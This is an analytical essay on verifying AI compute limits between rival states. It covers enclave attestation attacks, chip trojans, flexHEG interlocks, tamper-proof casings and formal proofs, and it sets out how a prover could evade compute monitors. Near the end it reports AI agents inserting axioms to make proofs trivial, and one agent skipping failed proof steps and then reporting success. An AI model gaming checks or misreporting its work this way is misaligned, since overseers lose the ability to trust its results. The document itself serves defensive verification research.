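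The attack's low cost matters because defenders of enclaves had often argued that physical attacks need a specialised laboratory. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the equipment at about $170,000. Using second-hand parts, they extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that still had the vendor's fully trusted status, which let them sign reports for software that had no protection. By presenting another computer's GPU attestation as their own, they also passed Nvidia's check while running work outside any enclave.

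The vendors did not dispute the results. Intel said of Battering RAM and WireTap that its memory encryption was never meant to stop an attacker with physical access, and it did not plan to add the attacks to the public register of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix, again because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel offers an optional integrity check on recent processors that gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But it told the TEE.fail researchers that no update could change the memory encryption in existing chips, and the researchers expect attacks of this type to work for the foreseeable future.

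Designers of attestation schemes often limit the attacks they consider in the same way. *PAL*M* (2026), which attests properties of large generative models on Intel TDX and the Nvidia H100, excludes attacks on the memory connection and even the physical swapping of GPUs from its threat model.

The boundary is reasonable for cloud computing, because the provider guards the building and would lose its customers if it attacked them. But the closest existing parallel to an AI agreement is a blockchain network that accepts a stranger's machine based on its attestation. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator in one such network, BuilderNet, could extract secrets and trade on them without detection. After they disclosed their work, operators of several networks began to check that machines were in secure locations or to admit only processors known to be held by trustworthy parties.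 An AI verifier can't use this remedy unchanged, because the machines it wants to check are in the prover's building. It would need tamper-resistant enclosures or its own guards.

The attacks also weaken the case for random checks, which deter only a cheater who fears exposure. KU Leuven warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace. A report signed with a stolen key passes every signature check, so examining 30,000 such reports would reveal no more than examining 300. To detect the fraud, a verifier would need evidence from outside the chip.

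Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) look beyond physical access to what remains exposed when TDX works as designed. The host still shares physical hardware with the protected virtual machine, which can reveal information through timing. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues expected larger clusters to create more opportunities for such leaks. These leaks are mainly a risk to the party with secrets in the enclave, which in an inspection could be the verifier with its hidden test questions.

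### The dispute over the H20

A prover that did not make its own chips may also worry that they contain backdoors, a concern China has raised publicly. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors allowing remote access or control, and its chief security officer argued a few days later that built-in kill switches would help hackers.

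Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require location verification for advanced chips under export control. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that ordinary attestation depends on the vendor's keys and does not show where a machine is. One way to check location is to time how quickly a chip answers a server in a known place. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a signed reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. This check also depends on the signing key staying secret, because a device near the server could use a stolen key to answer for a chip on another continent.

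Petrie and Aarne describe a more intrusive option, in which modified firmware would let an accelerator keep working only if the manufacturer or a regulator occasionally authorised it. Officials in Washington could see this as a way to enforce an agreement, but to officials in Beijing it would look like the remote shutdown that China's regulator had complained about.

Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to reassure its Chinese customers, but a denial can't show that a proprietary chip has no hidden function. Attestation can't show it either, because the vendor under suspicion wrote the firmware and certified the keys. China may have had other motives, such as steering buyers towards Chinese chips. An agreement would have to cope with both real fears and bargaining positions, which outsiders can't easily tell apart. If one side makes the monitor, the other always has a plausible reason to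 reject it or dispute its findings, even if the monitor contains no hardware trojan (a malicious change made during design or manufacture).

### Where this evidence is enough

Confidential computing is usually good enough between a company and its customer. The customer can choose a cloud provider with a reputation to protect, and the chip vendor has little to gain from helping either side cheat the other. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, judges it probably good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity, including commercial models. It seems premature to claim, as he did in April 2026, that the approach of the 2024 pilot could already be applied at scale. The Gemini test in August ran on a single GPU, and its technical report leaves clusters for future work.

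A domestic regulator's task is harder if the company owns its machines, because the company then has the physical access that the attacks require. But the regulator can also send inspectors, question employees under threat of prosecution, or order the company to run the test in someone else's data centre. An attested result backed by these powers is strong evidence, but without them it shows little about a company that is willing to open its own servers. Petrie and Aarne suggest that cloud providers could serve as trusted intermediaries for domestic rules, but doubt that states could find an intermediary they all trusted with such a deep view of their AI programmes.

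Rival states cannot rely on this evidence, whichever side makes the chip. If the United States runs American chips, China has to trust that the vendor has not given Washington a copy of the key. If China runs American chips, the United States has less reason to doubt the vendor, but China controls the building and can afford equipment costing $1,000. China would also doubt the chip, as it did the H20. Chinese chips would raise the same problems in reverse. Harack warns that commercial confidential computing was not designed to withstand the great powers, and that it might be foolhardy to bet against the United States or China if either tried hard to break it.

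Attestation could still catch a company that broke an agreement without its government's help, if the company was unable or unwilling to attack its own hardware. For stronger protection, Baker and colleagues call for open, thoroughly vetted security designs that chipmakers would adopt in their leading products, and warn that insecure chips may need replacing. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware features to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturers start work.

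## Monitoring electronics that both sides could inspect

Rival states have little reason to trust evidence from commercial chips, because one side, or a company it could influence, made them. The two states could instead design a monitoring device together, inspect it as closely as they liked, and both rely on it. Nuclear arms control researchers have worked on this idea for about three decades, using much simpler electronics than a data centre would need.

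### The information barrier

Inspectors enforcing a treaty on dismantling warheads need a way to confirm that an object is a warhead rather than an empty casing. Radiation detectors can do this because plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays and neutrons in characteristic patterns. But the same patterns show what a warhead contains and give clues to its design, which no nuclear state will disclose. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) describes this as a paradox, since inspectors must become confident that an item is authentic while learning nothing about it.

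The usual answer was the information barrier, a closed box containing the electronics that analyse the detector's reading. The secret data stay in the box, and the inspector sees only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. The host, the state that owns the warhead, must be sure that the box leaks nothing through its lights, its power cable or a hidden transmitter. The inspector needs assurance that nobody has rigged the box to turn green for anything the host puts in front of it. Barak and colleagues consider such barriers vulnerable to snooping and tampering.

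The inspector can examine the box only before the measurement, because the host won't hand over a device that has held warhead data. The two sides can therefore build several identical boxes. The inspector chooses one at random for the measurement and takes the others home to dismantle. Aumann and Lindell's example of the ten scrambled programs works the same way.

A barrier can test an item by checking for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or by comparing the item with a template taken from a reference warhead. Glaser, Barak and Goldston noted in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that negotiators had so far preferred attributes, partly because attribute tests can work without a secret reference item. But these tests miss some kinds of cheating and, unlike templates, can't distinguish one type of warhead from another.

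American laboratories built working instruments. Sandia National Laboratories' Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) compared an item's gamma-ray spectrum with a stored template. Brookhaven National Laboratory's Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET) analysed more detailed spectra on a computer with no permanent memory, so cutting the power erased the secret data.

In 2007, the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began jointly developing an information barrier that was simple enough for both to check. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear state and British staff acting as inspectors. They used radioactive cobalt in place of the warhead's plutonium, so neither country risked revealing a real secret.

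Researchers at Princeton later built a barrier based on the 6502, a processor from 1975 that powered the Apple II home computer. It has a few thousand transistors, compared with 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, so an expert can follow its entire layout under a microscope. It is also very unlikely that anyone in 1975 planted a backdoor for warhead inspections decades later. Somebody could still swap an old chip for a modern fake, so the inspector would have to check the physical chips as well as their design.

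No treaty has adopted an information barrier to authenticate warheads. American and Russian inspectors used neutron counters under the START treaties for the easier task of checking whether objects declared non-nuclear really were. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* concludes that three decades of work failed to produce mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal chips. It quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system."

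### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Barak and colleagues wanted to avoid the trusted computer. In their method, a beam of neutrons passes through a warhead onto an array of bubble detectors, small containers in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, with no need for electronics. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads the detectors with the "negative" of the picture that a genuine warhead would produce.

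Suppose every detector should end with 5,000 bubbles, the maximum that Glaser and Goldston (2015) used in their simulations. The host preloads 3,000 bubbles where a genuine warhead would let 2,000 neutrons register, and 1,000 where it would let 4,000 register. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 5,000, and the inspector sees a uniform image that reveals nothing secret. If someone has replaced part of the warhead with a denser metal, and a detector registers only 1,500 neutrons instead of 2,000, it ends at 4,500. The typical random variation is √5,000, or about 71, so a shortfall of 500 stands out clearly.

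The host could still bring a fake warhead and an array preloaded to match it. To prevent this, the host must prepare two arrays, and the inspector randomly chooses which one to use on a reference warhead and which on the item under test. Half the time, an array made for the fake will be used on the reference warhead and produce a visible mismatch. Glaser and Goldston put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. A cheating host's chance of escaping detection halves with each round, so after five it is 1/32, or about 3%.

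*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* reports calculations in which the method reliably detected missing material. *Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* describes a first physical test, which used steel and aluminium cubes instead of warheads. Weapons specialists also studied the method in a tabletop exercise at Sandia in September 2014, described in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015). But the method works only if the reference warhead is genuine, and both sides have to guard it between inspections.

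Goldston argued that the two sides should develop the device together and keep it simple, so that each would recognise it on arrival. The American Physical Society article *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* reported relatively little progress since 2014, and relatively little need for it. Three decades of work on joint electronics without an accepted device show that the problem is hard, but because demand was low, they don't show what a well-funded effort with a treaty at stake could achieve.

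Data centres have no direct equivalent of the bubble detector. Their secrets are already digital, so a monitor that compares them must either read them with a chip or rely on a mathematical proof.

### What a chip can hide

Most chip designers own no factory. They send a finished layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips to order, and get back chips whose insides they can't easily see. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) points out that the designer must then trust the foundry not to have inserted a hardware trojan. It describes A2, a trojan that researchers demonstrated in 2016, as the stealthiest such attack up to then. The circuit A2 adds is too small to notice, but once triggered, it gives the attacker a lasting hold on the software.

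A foundry can also plant a trojan without adding any circuit. Transistors work because manufacturers dope the silicon, adding traces of other elements that leave some regions with extra electrons and others with too few. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2018), which extends work from 2013, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues changed the type of doping in existing transistors. All the wiring still looked correct. In one example, the altered chip's random number generator passed its tests but had become predictable enough for an attacker to guess secret keys. Inspectors can detect such changes with an electron microscope technique that shows electrical charge rather than shape, but they must first strip the chip down to its transistors.

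This kind of examination destroys the chip, so the parties can apply it only to a sample. They would pick chips at random from each delivery, photograph them layer by layer, and compare the pictures with the agreed design. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a discussion on a forum run by the blockchain research group Flashbots, suggests mixing in some deliberately altered chips to test whether the inspectors notice. It also notes that a half-destroyed chip may no longer be able to authenticate itself, and that a dishonest inspector could claim to have found a nonexistent trojan.

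Random sampling protects the verifier better than the prover. Suppose the prover installs 30,000 monitoring devices and the inspectors destroy 300 others picked at random from the same batches. If 1% of the devices have a trojan that the inspectors would recognise, the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That may satisfy a verifier worried about a large training run, since the prover would need to compromise thousands of devices to hide the run. But if the verifier's government has tampered with a single device to steal a model, the sample has only about a 1% chance of including that device.

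Random inspection also can't prove that a trojan is absent. Inspectors will miss any kind of trojan they can't recognise, however many chips they sample. They will also miss a weakness in the agreed design, because a chip with that weakness still matches the design.

Other defences require trust in a different party. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) describes logic encryption, in which the foundry makes a chip whose circuits work only after the design's owner has loaded a secret key. This makes it harder for the foundry to tamper usefully, but two rival states would have to agree on who holds the key. A state can also make its own chips. *Trusted Chips*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts 82 suppliers accredited by the US defence department in early 2024, of which 16 offered foundry services. Domestic production gives only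 that state a reason to trust the chips, and even its trust may be misplaced. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, a researcher named Hicks warned that spies could compromise a foundry on American soil too.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) assessed countermeasures from design to manufacture and found that no single technique gives sufficient protection. It recommends several layers of defence, with the strongest reserved for chips whose compromise would do the most harm. It also proposes that neutral verification authorities check the work and that manufacturers share data in ways that protect their trade secrets. Cankaya and colleagues are more pessimistic, based on the same survey. They single out malicious circuit designs bought from third parties, doping trojans and the replacement of a whole chip inside its package, and stress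 that no update can repair any of these after installation.

The recommendation suits a treaty monitor in one respect, because a small chip made in the tens of thousands could receive far more scrutiny than every processor in a data centre. But the neutral authority would need staff and laboratories that both Washington and Beijing accepted, and Ilhan and colleagues present such bodies only as a proposal.

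### A guarantee processor beside every AI chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would apply the idea of a jointly inspected device to AI. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple compare such hardware to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove how far a car had travelled. A flexHEG device would similarly measure what an AI chip had done, and could also stop the chip if the parties configured it to.

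Petrie and Aarne divide the device into two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer that reads data about the AI chip's work, checks it against agreed rules and signs a certificate of the result. The secure enclosure is a casing that protects the processor and the AI chip from physical tampering. Only the certificate has to leave the building, so the prover can show that it followed a rule without revealing its model.

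The guarantee processor can be much simpler than the AI chip. It doesn't have to compete on speed, so its designers can publish everything about it without giving away trade secrets, and engineers can verify some of its logic with machine-checked proofs. To guard against trojans, Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips and using field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. An FPGA's regular structure makes irregularities easier to spot. The user can also arrange the same logic in many ways, so a foundry can't easily predict where a trojan would have an effect.

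Another precaution is to install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and let the majority decide. Petrie and Aarne warn that adding suppliers also raises the chance that one processor is malicious and can be used to sabotage the AI chip.

The processor's position matters as much as its design. A monitor attached to the side of a machine has to rely on readings that the prover might falsify. Petrie and Aarne would instead place an "interlock" on the data path, so that all data and instructions for the AI chip pass through it. The interlock can encrypt what leaves the enclosure and control which other devices receive the key. It can therefore identify which chips are working together, and it requires little information about how the AI chip works inside.

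The closer the interlock sits to the AI chip, the faster it must be. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory, 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 over its connection to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take the equivalent of about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power respectively. They favour placing the interlock at the network connection, where it could be a modified network card that third parties fit to existing servers. Traffic between neighbouring chips would bypass the card, so it would have to treat linked chips as one unit.

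FlexHEG is mostly a design on paper. In their April 2025 report, Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an AI chip's power consumption in fine detail, which is a useful cross-check but far from an interlock.

### One over-limit run

The earlier example shows how the interlock would work. In that example, a training run uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations on 30,000 chips, which exceeds the limit of 10²⁶ operations.

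1. The prover declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor creates an encryption key and sends it only to the devices on the list. An international body could also have to approve the list.
2. Every chip restarts, which clears its memory. Each interlock gives itself a random session number and sets its count of operations to zero.
3. The chips begin to train. Whenever a chip sends partial results to another, its interlock attaches a log with the latest known count for every chip that has contributed to them.
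4. The receiving interlock adds any new session numbers to its own log. If it already has a number, it keeps the higher count.
5. Each interlock adds up the counts in its log. After about 96 days the total reaches 10²⁶, and the interlocks stop the run.

The separate counts in step 4 prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A single running total would add the 3,000 operations to A's 2,000 and give 5,000. The log records 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes 28 bytes, and the log for all 30,000 chips takes less than a megabyte.

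Under the rule in the example, the run may continue if the developer's current best model has passed the agreed tests. The parties could design the interlocks to accept a signed test certificate as permission. If they instead chose a device that only verifies, the run would finish after about 116 days, but any certificate for the finished weights would show 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

The prover could try to hide operations from the count by saving a checkpoint on day 96, restarting the chips to reset their counts, and loading the checkpoint as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne would delay all data from outside the cluster, perhaps for three months, unless an auditor has confirmed an explanation for it. By their calculation, this delay would stretch a run of 10²⁷ operations to at least 30 months. It would be much less effective here, because the prover has only 2 × 10²⁵ operations left, which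 take another 19 days. The prover would still get its forbidden model, three months late. To stop a small overshoot like this, the agreement would have to insist on audited explanations.

The prover could also split the run between two groups of 15,000 chips and claim that the groups were unrelated. Training chips exchange results constantly, so Petrie and Aarne think that delaying outside data by even a few seconds would slow such a scheme considerably. The same delay would irritate people waiting for a chatbot's answer. Data could enter without delay or explanation if it was logged and the total stayed small.

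The greatest weakness is Petrie and Aarne's assumption that each interlock can accurately count its AI chip's operations from the chip's internal counters, the code it receives or its power use. If the chips were rigged to report only half their operations, the recorded total would reach just 6 × 10²⁵ by the end of the run, and nothing would stop the run. As a check, the guarantee processor could recalculate a random part of the AI chip's results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be as fast as one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, though they say a slower processor might be enough.

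Operations are also among the easier things to check, but the devices would need a full record of the calculations and how they fit together to establish whether a cluster is doing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, or whether it ran a safety test properly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 chips would add a gigabyte to this record every second, too much for each device to store its own copy. They consider a way to do this recording the most valuable breakthrough for flexHEG, but think it needs significant research.

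### The casing

None of this works if the prover can open the casing and rewire the interlock. The choice of enclosure depends on whether the parties want to detect cheating or prevent it.

| Type of enclosure | Effect of a breach | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | Leaves a mark for inspectors to find | The prover can use the chip until the next inspection |
| Physically unclonable function | Destroys a secret key that the device derives from the casing's unique electrical properties, so it can no longer sign certificates | Deriving the key may take seconds, too slow to stop some attacks |
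| Tamper-responsive | Sensors trigger the erasure of secrets or the destruction of the chip | Needs battery power when unplugged, and a false alarm could destroy a working chip |

Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to destroy a chip on purpose, including a voltage surge from charged capacitors and a tiny amount of material that burns at high temperature. The voltage surge would be the easiest to add to existing hardware.

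AI chips are hard to seal because they give off a lot of heat and the machines break down. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the casing without providing an opening for tools. At the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a cluster of 30,000 chips would have about 14 unexpected interruptions a day. Some would require a repair inside an enclosure, which would give someone an opportunity to tamper. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing spare chips inside so that a unit can keep running after a few failures.

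Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best current secure enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Four products, made by IBM and Private Machines, are certified to the strictest level of FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne found no public report that anyone had broken these four, but researchers had broken an older IBM device. Little information about the defences is public, so the lack of reported attacks may partly reflect a lack of outside testing. Some Cold War seals can apparently be opened without leaving a trace.

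For a verifier, that cost matters more than whether a single attack is possible. Suppose a skilled team leaves a visible trace on only one in every 100 enclosures it opens. If the prover had to open all 30,000, about 300 would show traces, and inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A spy who needs to open only one enclosure would almost certainly go undetected. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* doubts that full assurance against a highly capable adversary is possible in the near future, if ever, and therefore proposes using cameras, sensors and possibly guards as well as seals.

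### Who could switch the chips off

A device that blocks forbidden work could also be used to block permitted work. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of independent security blocks into each AI chip, each of which checks for a valid licence. An attacker would have to disable a very large number of them to use the chip without permission. The chip's owner would face the same obstacle if the issuer wrongly withheld a licence.

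FlexHEG would also rely on licences if the parties wanted to be able to change the rules, because a prover could otherwise decline to install a stricter version. Each licence would expire after a set period and state the oldest version of the rules that it permits. With three-month licences, a prover could ignore a new rule for up to three months. A one-way link could deliver the licences into a sealed site without letting any data out.

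To prevent one state from controlling the devices, Petrie and Aarne propose that the devices accept a change only if a minimum number of agreed parties have signed it. Replacing all the rules could require more signatures than slightly adjusting a limit. The right number is hard to choose. If three of five parties must sign, any three can impose a rule on the other two. If all five must sign, no state can have a hostile rule forced on it, but any one party can block an urgent security repair. If licences also needed all five signatures, any one party could shut down every chip by refusing to sign.

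One safeguard is a minimal set of rules that nobody can revoke, under which the chips would always run at reduced speed. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge a serious drawback, which is that nobody could fix a security flaw in these rules without the users' cooperation. The permitted speed is also hard to set, because a high one would weaken the agreement and a low one would give a state little protection.

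These safeguards cover decisions made openly, but a state could also misuse the devices in secret. It might steal signing keys, exploit a flaw in the licence check or trigger false tamper alarms that destroy a rival's chips during a crisis. China's complaint about the H20 shows how a country might react to such a device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that licensing would encourage cooperation by giving each country confidence that others were complying. That is plausible if all of them accept the same devices on the same terms. If one country imposes licensing on another through export controls, the other is more likely to build its own chips than to cooperate.

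A device that only verifies avoids most of this danger because it can't shut down a rival's data centre. It can still leak secrets or issue false certificates, and it can't stop a violation.

### Can rivals rely on the same chip?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that open design and joint oversight could earn the trust of both sides. It proposes that an international body develop the device, either from open projects such as OpenTitan, a published design for a security chip, or from scratch. The paper accepts that publishing a design isn't enough, citing suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. In a joint project, each side would have to justify every design choice to the other, which would make a hidden weakness much harder to introduce. Inspectors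 would oversee production, and national intelligence agencies would look for violations, as they do with nuclear weapons.

If the states could not cooperate that closely, all data could pass through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each state would then need to trust only its own bloc's processor. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the point where the outputs are compared, so Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Each bloc could also make the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not have the blocs make each other's guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licence check and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

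Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends that the field give much lower priority to general-purpose processors and AI chips that two rival states would both trust. He argues that nobody can prove that a chip contains no trojan, that doping attacks show how inventive attackers are, and that hardening a supply chain for even one country's security agencies takes years. He also wants a system that states could install on existing hardware within weeks or months. His alternative uses separate processors for each side and simple optical parts that both can inspect. Cankaya and colleagues accept that transparent designs and supply chains could add a layer of defence, but their system doesn't depend on them.

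For an agreement in the next few years, Cankaya has the stronger case. Arms controllers have not won acceptance even for a box that analyses a single radiation reading, sometimes with only a few thousand transistors. A Blackwell chip has 208 billion transistors, according to Nvidia, so a guarantee processor with 1/192 of its power might need about a billion. It would also have to handle fast network traffic without errors and receive updates for years. Joint design makes sabotage harder, but no existing inspection method could show two hostile states that a chip with this many transistors is free of it.

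FlexHEG could still be useful because its interlock could halt a run at 10²⁶ operations, whereas Cankaya's system is designed to produce evidence of a violation. The ability to halt a run matters most when the forbidden model is so valuable that a state would accept being caught. Allied governments, or a regulator and the companies it oversees, could also begin with devices that rivals would reject. Using them would show how often the enclosures fail and how well the guarantee processors handle real workloads.

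## Formal verification of the monitoring system

Inspection can't rule out trojans in a complex chip, but engineers can check whether a small monitor's design does what both sides agreed. Formal verification checks this for every possible input. It starts from a specification, which states precisely what the device must do, and a model, which describes precisely what its program or circuit does. Someone then writes a proof that the model always satisfies the specification, and a computer checks every step.

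### A gate that releases only hashes

Suppose an American monitor in a Chinese data centre may send only hashes home, so China fits a gate to the outgoing cable. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so China's first specification is that, for every message, the gate sends either exactly 32 bytes or nothing. The gate's program sends a message if it is 32 bytes long and otherwise sends nothing.

The proof has two cases. If the message is 32 bytes long, the gate sends those 32 bytes, and otherwise it sends nothing. Both outcomes satisfy the specification, and the two cases cover every message. Testing could never cover every message, because there are 2²⁵⁶ possible 32-byte messages alone.

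If the programmer stored the length in a single byte, which counts up to 255 and then restarts from 0, the gate would record a 288-byte message as having 32 bytes and release all of it. Tests with messages of up to 255 bytes would miss the error. The proof would fail at the first case, because a recorded length of 32 would no longer guarantee a real length of 32. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports a similar error, found while verifying xv6, a small operating system for teaching. Its count of the links to a file could wrap round to a negative number and crash the system.

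The corrected gate meets its specification but does not protect China. A malicious monitor could send 32 bytes of stolen model weights at a time, and the gate would pass them on because they have the right length. At 1,000 messages a second, the two-terabyte model in the earlier example would leak in about two years. A better specification would require the output to be the SHA-256 hash of the monitored traffic, so the gate would have to calculate the hash itself.

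Proving that is harder but still feasible. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI-written code for SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, with a machine-checked proof that the code matches a mathematical model of the function.

### What engineers have proved

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program on the machine can access. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly code. The proof is roughly 200,000 lines long, over 20 for each line of code, and originally took about 20 person-years.

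The proof works by refinement. An abstract specification describes what the kernel may do, a more detailed one describes how, and the C code implements it. The proof shows that each lower layer does only what the layer above allows. Later work extended this chain to the machine code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that the verified kernel runs on only one processor core, and that its proof excludes devices that write directly to memory. Fast network cards normally work this way, so a monitor on a busy cable would need a proof that covers them.

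The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested verified software on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Engineers used seL4 on an autonomous helicopter to keep untrusted components from interfering with critical ones. In the trials, a red team started with control of a less critical component and tried to take over the flight controls, but could not.

In *flexHEG*, a talk promoting guarantee hardware for AI chips, Dalrymple (2025) said HACMS had shown that software can be "completely free of exploitable bugs". He made an exception for supply-chain and electromagnetic attacks, and was less sure that anyone could secure hardware against physical attack. The trial alone can't support his claim about software, because it shows only that one team did not find a way in. The isolation proof is stronger evidence, but it covers the kernel and not every program running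 on it.

Hardware security modules are closer to a treaty monitor in size and purpose. They store secret keys and sign or decrypt data without revealing the keys. *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (2023) describes Knox, a method for proving that a module's hardware and software work correctly and leak no secrets. Knox relies on people to write annotations and guide the proof software. *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* (2021) proves a narrower claim, that in its model of the commands a module accepts, no sequence of commands reveals a key created as non-extractable. A flaw in the module's circuits could still reveal the key.

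### A small device that checks a large one

A monitor may need a fast processor to analyse its data, but proving such a processor correct is beyond current methods. *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh et al., 2019) describes TrustGuard, a design that avoids this problem by placing a small checking device, the Sentry, on the only path between the computer and the outside world.

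The processor sends the Sentry the result of each instruction it executes. The Sentry repeats the arithmetic and uses cryptographic codes to check that each value read from memory is the one last written there. It releases an output only if software signed by a trusted authority produced it and was executed correctly. Because the processor supplies the intermediate results, the Sentry can check several instructions at once. In simulations, a Sentry running at half the processor's clock speed and checking eight instructions at a time slowed the processor by about 15%.

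The prototype Sentry has 3,543 lines of hardware description, the code from which engineers generate a circuit. By comparison, one simple processor has 7,270 lines, and three more complex ones have between 15,450 and 22,827. The Sentry's small size makes it a good candidate for formal verification. Its designers call it "amenable" to this but have not proved it correct.

If someone did, two states could accept a monitor with a complex processor that neither of them trusted, as long as both trusted the Sentry. The Sentry would not suit the AI chips themselves, because the design covers a single processor core and its simulated link carried 16 gigabytes a second, a tiny fraction of an H100's memory traffic. The design also assumes that attackers have no physical access to the Sentry, so the device would need a secure enclosure or guards.

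### Accepting a proof from a rival

In a machine-checked proof, each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Finding the steps can take years, but a program called a proof checker can confirm them. If a Chinese laboratory wrote a proof about the gate, American engineers could check it on their own computers with a checker they had written themselves, so they would not need to trust the laboratory.

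Checking the whole xv6 proof takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich first wrote it in the proof system Rocq, then had an AI agent translate it into another, Lean. The translation exposed an error in the tool that produces the Lean version of the processor model. Two states could likewise use several proof checkers so that they rely less on any one.

A dishonest author could still include an assumption that makes the proof trivial. AI agents have done this without anyone telling them to cheat. An agent working on xv6 ran into a bug without recognising it and added a new axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof. In Philipp's project, an agent used a similar command to get past failed proof steps, then reported success. Both sides should therefore have the checker list every axiom behind the final theorem. For xv6, this takes 17 of the 81 minutes.

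They must also read the theorem. The xv6 proof has about 1.6 million lines, but the definitions needed to understand its main theorem take up only about 26,000. About 21,000 of those belong to an existing model of the RISC-V processor design. A gate that only calculated hashes would need a much shorter specification.

Even with a valid proof, each party has to accept four things.

| What each party must accept | How it can reduce the risk | What could still go wrong |
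|---|---|---|
| The specification says what the parties meant | Experts on both sides read it and test the device against independent equipment | Both sides overlook the same requirement |
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | Each side builds its own or uses several | The checkers share a flaw |
| The compiler, which turns source code into machine code, does so faithfully | They prove the machine code directly or use a verified compiler | The tools that feed the code into the proof contain an error |
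| The manufactured chip matches the model in the proof | They compare chips with the model and inspect samples | Inspectors miss a fault or trojan |

Engineers have made the most progress with the compiler. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorem about the exact bytes that the xv6 machine loads, so they did not need to trust the compiler. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes another option, the CompCert compiler, which has a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of programs in a realistic subset of C. Philipp used an ordinary compiler, which could introduce an error that the proof would not cover.

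Harack argues that all parties can inspect every byte of the verification code and prove it correct for its purpose. This is realistic for a small program whose purpose the parties can state exactly. The proof does not show that the chip will run the program as the formal model predicts.

### Where proofs stop

A proof can't catch a violation of a requirement that is missing from the specification. One of Philipp's AI agents wrote code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections, and swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. The code passed every proof check because the specification did not cover their order. The error was found only when the first encrypted message failed in a test against OpenSSH, a widely used independent program. A new treaty monitor would have no established program to be tested against, so each side might have to write its own version from the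 agreed text and compare the two.

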